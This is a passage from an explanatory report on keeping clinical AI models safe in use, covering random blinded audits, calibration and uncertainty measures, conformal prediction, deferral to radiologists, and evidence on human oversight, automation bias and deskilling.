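A blinded random audit deals with the contaminated labels. The hospital draws images at random from everything the model has processed, and radiologists read them without seeing the model's output. Random selection makes the sample representative of all patients, including those whose images nobody would otherwise examine again. Blinding keeps the model's mistakes out of the reference labels. A second reader can settle difficult cases, and reading the images promptly removes much of the delay.

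Nash and colleagues propose a random audit for AI that reports normal X-rays on its own, a use that UK law does not currently allow. Without radiologists reading these images, hospitals would lose their usual checks for discrepancies, and the team considers adverse-event reports insufficient because staff report so few device problems. The audit samples only images that the AI has called normal. In the X-ray example, this would take about as long as sampling all images. The false omission rate, which Fazilati and colleagues define as the share of negative results that are wrong, would rise only from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the hospital would still need about 1,400 readings to detect the change. A reader who knows that the AI called every image normal may also expect to find nothing, so it is better to mix in some images that triggered alerts.

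A radiologist can check whether last week's X-ray showed a finding, but no audit can establish whether a treated patient would otherwise have gone into septic shock. For models whose predictions lead to treatment, Feng and colleagues point to earlier proposals to give randomly chosen patients no model-based recommendation, when that is ethical. These patients' outcomes would show what happens without the model's influence. This is easier to defend when the model's benefit is uncertain than when staff have good reason to believe it saves lives.

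The main objection to audits is that they take up radiologists' time. At two minutes per reading, 100 images a day take a radiologist more than three hours, and Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%. But the hospital can concentrate its readings in periods when drift is more likely. If it knows that a new scanner is arriving, or an input monitor detects a change, it can read 500 images a day instead of 100. It would then find 69 true cases in about three days. It would still need about 1,400 readings in total, but the model would miss roughly 14 extra patients instead of 70.

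## How far can a model's stated uncertainty be trusted?

An audit measures how often a model is wrong, but a radiologist has to decide about one image at a time. A model's stated uncertainty should help with that decision. Developers can make it fairly reliable for cases that resemble their test data, but it tends to become less reliable as cases drift away from that data, which is when the radiologist most needs it.

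### Noise and lack of knowledge

A model can be unsure because an X-ray is ambiguous. A faint shadow might be an early tumour in half of the patients who have it and a harmless scar in the others, and collecting more such images would only confirm the even split. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data. A model can also be unsure because it has seen few similar cases, such as images from a new scanner. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and training on more images from that scanner would reduce it.

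*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, points out that noise is irreducible only while the model gets the same kinds of input. A CT scan or blood test might separate the tumours from the scars. The hospital should therefore order another test when an image is ambiguous, and have more images labelled when the scanner is unfamiliar to the model.

A single score can't tell the hospital which of these it needs to do. Suppose four models, trained separately on the same data, each give image A a 50% chance of showing the finding. For image B, two of them give 5% and two give 95%. The average is 50% for both images, but the models agree that A is ambiguous and disagree about B. A popular formula separates the two using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% chance and zero for a certainty:

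entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement

For image A this gives 1 = 1 + 0, so all of the uncertainty is noise. For image B it gives 1 = 0.29 + 0.71, so most of it is lack of knowledge.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms incoherently, applying each to several quantities. It also shows that the disagreement term can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. For example, if all four models had learned the same mistake from their shared data, they would agree and the term would be zero. A hospital that buys a product with an "epistemic uncertainty" display should ask how the provider calculates the figure and whether it rises on images the model gets wrong.

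### Why a confidence score is not a probability of being right

Most neural network classifiers end by converting raw outputs, called logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1. This conversion doesn't guarantee that predictions scored 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, even though the scores look like probabilities.

Training can push a model's confidence scores too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an older five-layer network, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a 110-layer network that was more accurate but much too confident. Networks usually learn by minimising a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Raising p from 90% to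 99%, for instance, cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. The network's accuracy on new images may not justify that confidence.

In one of the team's training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the model's probabilities became less well calibrated. A developer who chose the most accurate version would therefore have chosen a badly calibrated one. The researchers also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, though they do not claim to have proved the cause.

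Some newer models are overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a model's scores are too high or too low without measuring them.

### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts cases into bins by their stated probability, then compares the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency:

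ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Guo's team applied this formula to a model's confidence in its chosen label, but it also works for the probability of a single finding. Suppose the X-ray model's scores fall into three groups.

| Average stated probability | Images | Images that show the finding | Observed frequency | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
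| 1% | 860 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.004 |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.010 |
| 90% | 40 | 25 | 62.5% | 0.011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | | 0.025 |

When the model states a 90% chance of disease, it is wrong more than a third of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is still only 2.5 percentage points, because ECE is an average over all images and only 40 in 1,000 get such a score. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between stated and observed rates in any bin, is 27.5 points here, so reporting it would have made the problem visible.

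*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists seven weaknesses of ECE. One is that a useless model can get a perfect score. Because 5% of the images show the finding, a model that gave every X-ray a 5% chance of it would have an ECE of zero, yet it could not distinguish between patients. Another is that small probabilities produce small errors even when they are wrong by a large factor. In the table, the stated 1% is nearly double the true frequency but adds only 0.004.

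The Brier score avoids the first of these weaknesses. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not, so lower is better. The useless model scores 0.048 and the model in the table scores 0.034, so the Brier score ranks them correctly. But it depends on both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so a worse score doesn't show on its own which of the two has declined.

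ECE also depends on the size of the test set and how the analyst bins the predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 images a 50% chance each. By luck alone, the observed frequency will differ from 50% by about four percentage points on average. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that this noise makes the measured error positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 10,000 images the average gap would be only 0.4 points, so a provider with a larger test set can report a lower ECE for an equally well-calibrated model. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of cases generally give less biased results than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins depends on the sample size.

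According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate a common version of calibration error without making assumptions about the data. An expected calibration error (ECE) reported without the number of cases and the binning method is therefore close to meaningless. A reliability diagram, which plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies, is more informative if it also gives the number of cases at each point. For clinical models, Fazilati and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score and the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

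### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The developer divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, chosen to give the lowest −ln(p) penalty on held-out labelled cases. With T = 2, a stated probability of 95% becomes 81%. For a single finding, the images keep the same ranking by probability, so sensitivity and specificity don't change if the hospital adjusts its alert threshold to match. Guo's team found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of its datasets.

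But one number can't correct every error. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 50%. In the table above, T = 2 would lower the 90% to 75%, which is closer to the truth, but it would raise the 30% to 40% and the 1% to 9%. That model overstates the risk in all three groups, so it needs a downward shift as well. Platt scaling, an older method, adds a second number that can shift the scores down.

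An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points. If five models give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 95%, 90%, 70%, 40% and 30%, the average is 65%, but a hospital using only the first model would see 95%. Ensembles can improve both accuracy and calibration, but five models need about five times the computing power of one, and models that share training data can make the same mistakes.

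### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a score, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, is simple enough to do by hand. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps:

1. Hold out n labelled cases that the model has not trained on, and choose an acceptable error rate α.
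2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up, and take the score at that rank as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 20%. If a model gives an X-ray 48% for pneumonia, 31% for fluid, 15% for a tumour and 6% for normal, the set is pneumonia and fluid. If it gives another X-ray 93% for normal, the set contains only that label.

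The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's score, for its true label, together with the 99 held-out scores. If the new case is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. In general, this probability is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

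The counting argument holds even for a poor model. If the model's scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the correct label 90% of the time, but they would be too large to be useful. The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but patients from before and after a scanner change generally are not.

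The 90% is also an average over the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. With one sample of 99 cases, the long-run rate will typically lie between about 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, it will typically lie between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000.

### What 90% coverage can hide

Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the correct label. Suppose it is 92% for the nine tenths of patients whose X-rays come from fixed machines, and 72% for the tenth whose X-rays come from portable ones:

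0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 82.8% + 7.2% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but among 1,000 patients the set omits the correct answer for 72 of the 900 in the large group and 28 of the 100 in the small one. This makes the error three and a half times as likely for a patient on a portable machine. If these are the sickest patients, who can't walk to the X-ray room, they are also the ones such errors harm most.

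A rare finding creates a worse problem. In the X-ray hospital, a system that always returned "absent" would have 95% coverage, above a 90% guarantee, but would miss every patient who needed treatment.

The developer can fix both problems by calculating a separate cut-off for each group or each label. If it sets the cut-off for "present" using only images that show the finding, the set will include "present" for at least 90% of the patients who have the finding. But to get 99 such images, the developer needs about 2,000 randomly chosen ones, and it needs still more for a separate guarantee for each type of machine. It also has to know which groups matter. A guarantee for every individual patient is impossible in general, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain, so nobody should tell a patient that there is a 90% chance that the set for their own X-ray is right.

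### When should the system defer?

Deferral is useful only if the model's doubtful cases include a disproportionate share of its errors. Plotting the error rate against the share of cases the model answers shows whether they do. The table gives invented daily figures for the 860 images that the X-ray model clears, with the most doubtful going to a radiologist first.

| Images sent to a radiologist | Share the model answers alone | Findings it still misses | Error rate | Findings per 100 extra readings |
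|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 | 0.58% | |
| 86 | 90% | 3 | 0.39% | 2.3 |
| 258 | 70% | 1.5 | 0.25% | 0.9 |
| 430 | 50% | 1 | 0.23% | 0.3 |

Reviewers find two of the five missed cases in the first 86 readings. If the scores carried no information, they would find half a case on average, and the error rate among the unreviewed images would stay at 0.58% however many images the hospital sent for review.

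How far down the table the hospital should go depends on the costs. A radiologist should read an image if

chance of a finding × cost of a miss > cost of a reading

The threshold is therefore one divided by the number of readings the hospital would accept to prevent one miss. If it would accept 100, the threshold is 1%, and on average only the first 86 images are worth reading. If it would accept 200, the threshold is 0.5%, and the next 172 are worth reading too. This assumes that the radiologist catches every finding. If the radiologist catches 80%, each reading prevents fewer misses on average, and the 1% threshold rises to 1.25%.

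This rule needs accurate probabilities around 1%, where ECE is least informative. If the model states 1% when the truth is 0.6%, the hospital will pay for readings that its costs don't justify, and if the truth is 2%, it will leave dangerous images unread. A hospital that doubts the probabilities can instead send a fixed number of the most doubtful images each day. It then needs only the order of the scores to be right, and it knows the workload in advance. But the number of readings won't rise on days when more images are risky.

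An "undecided" output, which the draft Annex 22 asks medicines manufacturers to consider, reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A hospital must decide who reads an X-ray marked undecided, how quickly, and what the referring doctor sees in the meantime. If the screen is blank where an alert normally appears, a busy doctor may take it as a normal result. Many products don't give an undecided output. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

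A provider can also inflate a model's accuracy figure by having it defer more cases, so the figure means little without the share of cases answered. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of AI for ear infections, recommends that diagnostic studies report how often outputs are uncertain. Hospitals should also check whose cases the system defers. If most deferred cases come from portable machines, patients examined with those machines will wait longer for a result.

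### What happens to stated uncertainty under drift

Ideally, a model would become less confident as its inputs became less familiar. The hospital would then see a growing queue of undecided images, which is inconvenient but safe. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison to test whether this happens. They trained image models in several ways and tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. They also tested models of text and of advertising clicks.

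Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error grew significantly with the distortion. On the advertising data with some inputs randomly changed, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures, and ensembles of five models gave most of the benefit. When models trained on handwritten digits received a completely different set of images, most methods still made highly confident predictions.

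The last result is the most worrying for deferral, because a confidence threshold can't catch cases where the model is confidently wrong. *Trust Issues* (2020), an early paper on health records, states in its subtitle that uncertainty estimation "does not enable reliable OOD detection on medical tabular data", where OOD (out-of-distribution) means unlike the training data. In Kopanitsa's four hospital systems, calibration often worsened before AUROC did.

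Blurring a photograph is an artificial kind of drift, and the results may not carry over to hospitals. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues used real changes instead in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying mammograms from different scanners and chest X-rays from different hospitals. Ensembles again improved calibration, as did starting from a foundation model (a large model already trained on a broad collection of images). Combining the two gave the best results overall.

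For single models, the team improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks with a small addition to the data for temperature scaling. They added unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. This presumably worked because images with no correct answer push the correction towards lower confidence. But it made calibration worse for familiar images on several tasks, and it often made ensembles worse calibrated under shift. A developer therefore has to decide whether calibration on familiar images or under shift matters more before knowing whether drift will occur.

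Newer models may hold up better than the ones from 2019. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that the calibration of current models stayed very stable under severe shift, partly because they began underconfident and moved towards the right level. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested foundation models for satellite images, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 for one of them under heavy simulated cloud. Temperature scaling left the error at 0.403 because it had been fitted only on clear images. Ensembles helped only partly. Using a final layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method, roughly halved the overconfidence in heavy cloud at comparable accuracy. The results vary so much with the model and the type of shift that a hospital can't rely on a general finding about "modern" models.

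A change in prevalence is the easiest case to correct. When the lung clinic closed, the finding went from 5% to 10% of images, and all the X-ray model's probabilities became too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small, fast models, gives the standard remedy, which is to shift every prediction's log-odds by the same amount. The finding's odds rose from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of 2.11. Multiplying each prediction's odds by 2.11 turns 32% into 50%, the share of alerts that were correct after the closure.

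This works only if images with the finding look the same as they did before, as do images without it, and if the hospital knows the new prevalence. Otherwise the hospital needs new labels. The survey cites a claim that as few as 50 labelled cases can recover most of the lost calibration. That may be true when outcomes are evenly split, but 50 random X-rays at the original prevalence would include only two or three with the finding, far too few to correct the high scores.

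### Conformal methods for changing data

Drift invalidates the counting argument behind conformal prediction. If a new scanner makes the model's errors larger, new scores no longer fall evenly among the old ones, and nominal 90% coverage could drop to 80% with the same cut-off. Using a separate cut-off for each label partly avoids this problem. The guarantee then holds even if prevalence changes, because it doesn't depend on how common each label is, as long as images with a given label still look like earlier images with that label.

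Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for a change in the mix of inputs by giving each held-out case a weight: how common its type is now, divided by how common it was before. Suppose portable machines used to produce 20% of images and now produce 50%. Each held-out portable image gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each fixed-machine image gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The cut-off is then the score at which the running total of weights reaches 90% of the sum of all weights, including the new case's.

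This is a form of importance weighting, so it fails if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes or a new type of case appears. It also needs accurate weights, which are easy to calculate for two types of machine but hard to estimate for whole images. Even in this simple example, 1,000 held-out images provide only about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the data change, but it needs a steady supply of correct labels. It adjusts the error rate α that it uses for the next case after checking each result:

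new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the last set omitted the correct label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size γ of 0.01, α falls by 0.009 after each miss, which makes the next sets larger, and rises by 0.001 after each success. Nine successes offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at about 10% even if the data keep changing.

That is an average over time, so the method can fail many patients in the weeks after a change and compensate later with very large sets. It suits a factory that tests every batch within hours better than a bank that waits a year to see who defaults. At the X-ray hospital, a separate α for patients with the finding would be updated from only about five audited cases a day. The labels must also come from blinded readings, or the method will adapt to some of the model's own mistakes.

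### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

Even a perfectly calibrated score helps only if people make better decisions with it. There is little evidence on whether they do, and most of it comes from experiments rather than routine use.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes a pre-registered experiment, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. They measured the accuracy and speed of people who received different kinds of prediction set. All the kinds contained the correct answer equally often, because a set that was right more often would help people even if its size conveyed nothing about uncertainty. Conformal sets improved people's decisions on the experimental tasks, but this does not show that they would help clinicians during a busy shift.

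*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is "underdefined". If a doctor sees only "pneumonia or fluid", she doesn't know which is likelier or how likely a tumour is. With calibrated probabilities, she could weigh each possibility by the harm of missing it. She might then order a CT scan because of a 15% chance of a tumour, which the set left out. The paper adds that researchers lack a clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

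There is less direct evidence from clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies in which clinicians were told how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI's stated certainty was high, possibly because clinicians stopped checking. In the other, explanations of the AI's recommendation helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's certainty was low.

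Showing performance figures doesn't necessarily increase trust either. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which clinicians' mean trust was 4.65 for an interface with the AI's performance figures and 4.95 for a familiar scoring rule. The AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether the figures helped clinicians catch mistakes.

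None of these studies followed patients to find out whether showing uncertainty or deferring cases led to better care. The argument for deferral is stronger than the argument for showing uncertainty, because deferral changes who examines the image and doesn't depend on how a reader interprets a percentage. But it still depends on the reader who receives the image, and on whether the model's uncertainty is high for the cases it is likely to get wrong.

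The fall in performance when the AI was highly certain comes from a single study, but hospitals should take it seriously because drift can make a model confidently wrong. A hospital that wants to show radiologists the model's confidence could first show it in some reading sessions, chosen at random, and hide it in the rest, then compare the results with blinded reference labels. It should analyze separately the images on which the model was confident but wrong, since showing confidence could improve average performance and still make radiologists worse at catching those errors.

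## When does human oversight reduce risk, and when does it fail?

A radiologist who checks a model's output can correct a mistake, accept it, or overturn a correct answer. Oversight lowers risk only if reviewers prevent more harm than they cause. In experiments, reviewers often accept a model's errors, especially if they are inexperienced. But breast-screening trials have had good results when software sorted mammograms by risk and radiologists gave the riskier ones more attention.

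### Review, supervision and audit

"Human oversight" can refer to several different jobs.

| Form | What a person does | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | Checks each result before anyone acts on it | Harm to the patient concerned | Takes the most time, and attention fades when errors are rare |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Watches the system at work and can override or stop it | Harm that is still developing | The person must notice the problem in time |
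| Audit after the fact | Examines a sample of past results | Repeats of the same error | Often comes too late for the patients in the sample |

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) use the common labels "human in the loop" for people who take part in decisions and "human on the loop" for people who supervise a system that otherwise runs alone. They recommend supervision for low-risk systems, such as software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes difficult ones to a person.

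An organisation usually needs more than one of these forms of oversight. Each rating from the manufacturing deviation tool looked reasonable to the quality team, and only a periodic review of many ratings exposed the error. But a periodic review would have done little to help a patient whose image the X-ray model had wrongly cleared that morning.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a radiologist's signature on every report achieves nothing unless it reduces harm to patients. The paper also recommends that people who handle individual cases pass what they learn to those who can change the system. In its example, a radiologist overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern of errors, and a committee then limits the AI to certain groups of patients.

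### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information, skill, time, authority and a motive to use them. A serious lack of any one can make the others useless.

Overseers need information they can use. According to Gaube and colleagues, useful cues include valid confidence estimates, unusual patterns of output and signs that a case differs from the training data. A loan officer who sees a credit score but not the application behind it has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

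A skilled reviewer can judge the case without the model and knows something about how the model fails. Even an excellent radiologist may not know that the software does badly on images from portable machines.

The time human review takes is easy to overlook. At two minutes each, the 860 images cleared by the X-ray model would take 29 hours to read, and a reader would come across a finding the model had missed about once every six hours. At 20 seconds each, the work would take less than five hours, but the hospital couldn't assume that readers would catch as many of the missed findings. Gaube and colleagues also point out that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring.

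Authority means the overseer can change the result while it still matters. A reviewer who needs a manager's approval for every override has little authority.

An overseer's motive depends on what the organisation rewards and punishes. If a hospital counts images read per hour, readers have a reason to agree with the model, because agreeing takes a second and disagreeing takes several minutes of writing. If it blames readers for misses but never for needless recalls, they will recall too many patients. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians take the blame for failures of a system they couldn't understand. A second overseer doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that neither of two formally appointed overseers would take responsibility.

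### When does review lower the number of errors?

Let e be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review removes e·c errors per output and adds (1 − e)·w new ones, so it lowers the total only if

e·c > (1 − e)·w

Suppose a radiologist at the X-ray hospital catches 60% of the model's errors and overturns 1% of its correct answers.

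| | Cleared images | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 860 | 140 |
| Wrong before review | 5 | 95 |
| Errors removed | 3 | 57 |
| Errors added | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Wrong after review | 10.6 | 38.5 |

The same radiologist removes more than half of the errors among the alerts but doubles the number of errors among the cleared images. Only one cleared image in 172 is wrong, so even a careful radiologist has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. To avoid adding errors overall, the radiologist would have to overturn fewer than one correct clearance in 285.

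But this count treats a missed finding and a needless recall as equally bad. A needless recall might mean another scan and a worrying week, while a missed tumour can be fatal. The hospital should therefore compare costs:

e·c × cost of a miss > (1 − e)·w × cost of a needless recall + cost of a reading

Ignoring reading time, the review is worthwhile if preventing one miss justifies about three needless recalls, a trade-off most hospitals would probably accept. The 29 hours of reading are harder to justify. The hospital could use the deferral thresholds described earlier to limit review to the most doubtful images.

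A loan officer who wrongly reverses a refusal may lose the bank money, while one who wrongly reverses an approval denies the applicant a loan. A bank that weighs only its own costs will therefore value reviewing approvals more than reviewing refusals.

The value of review also depends on how many findings the model misses. If the model missed only one a day, the radiologist would catch an average of 0.6 a day and still recall almost nine patients needlessly. If a new scanner raised the misses from five to ten a day and the catch rate stayed at 60%, the radiologist would catch six instead of three. But if the unfamiliar images cut the catch rate to 30%, the radiologist would still catch only three, and seven patients a day would go home undiagnosed, up from two before the new scanner.

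### A real version of the calculation

Germany's breast-screening programme provides similar figures from practice. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and any that either finds suspicious goes to a conference for discussion. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose an AI-supported viewer. The software tagged some examinations "normal", but radiologists still read them. A "safety net" alert appeared if a radiologist dismissed an examination that the software rated highly suspicious.

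The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

| | Examinations | Recalls | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 154,891 | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |
| All others | 105,848 | 9,698 | 1,659 | 6 |

Radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose examinations were tagged "normal" and who had no confirmed cancer, close to the 1% in the X-ray example. They made about 94 needless recalls for each cancer they found among the tagged examinations. At an average of 39 seconds per reading, reading every tagged examination once took about 1,700 hours.

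Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read these examinations, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower, instead of 2.5% lower. Whether detecting 20 cancers justifies about 1,900 recalls and 82 biopsies is a value judgment.

The 20 cancers may also understate what attentive readers could find. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", against 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. In the group without AI, radiologists who couldn't see the software's ratings found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 where at least one reader used the AI viewer. The tag may have made readers less careful, but the gap is only just larger than chance would readily explain. The radiologists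 also chose which examinations to read with AI, so the two groups weren't equivalent.

With the safety net, software checked the radiologist's reading, the reverse of the usual roles. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and these led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. They had to record their own opinion before an alert appeared, which made it harder for the software to influence their first reading. The study was observational, and at least one of its researchers is affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

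### Automation bias in image reading

A reviewer who accepts the model's mistakes has a lower catch rate, c, than their skill would suggest. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of this effect, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

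| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group often gave the wrong rating when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital that based its safety case on how well radiologists rate images in normal conditions could badly overestimate how many of the model's mistakes they catch. The drop is not an exact measure of automation bias, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. The "AI" was also simulated.

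False alarms can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software falsely marked aneurysms, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. This bias weakens the review of alerts, which is where review should help the X-ray hospital most.

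In other studies, AI errors also affected experienced readers less. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant breast cases, but accuracy remained steady among residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

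Automation bias means that a reader who has already seen the software's answer isn't an independent check on it, but people can still do better with the software than without it. In the radiography study, AI feedback improved accuracy overall even though the model was poor.

### Automation bias in diagnosis with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors who use a language model. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult normal recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

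In a trial, physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Participants' training included critical evaluation of AI output, so a course alone may not make a hospital's reviewers effective. The trial had no group without AI and none without training, so it can't show whether the training helped somewhat or whether the model was useful overall.

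Better information may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models supplied the ratings, so part of the gain may have come from a second opinion rather than greater vigilance. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong recommendation.

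Doctors don't always copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is encouraging, but the trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

### Do people and AI do better together?

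Catching errors is easier than achieving what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which people and AI together outperform either alone. Organisations often assume they will get synergy when they add a human reviewer to a good model.

The best-known evidence against that assumption is now mainly historical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits the review formula, because a person less accurate than the model will often overturn correct answers.

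Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something similar among doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

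Later work has been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks, and other recent work suggesting larger benefits from AI training or a more collaborative workflow. The older average is therefore a poor guide to any particular workflow today. A new workflow is better judged by whether the person has information that the model lacks, such as what the patient said that morning.

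### Skill loss

Reviewers can also lose the skill that makes their review useful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

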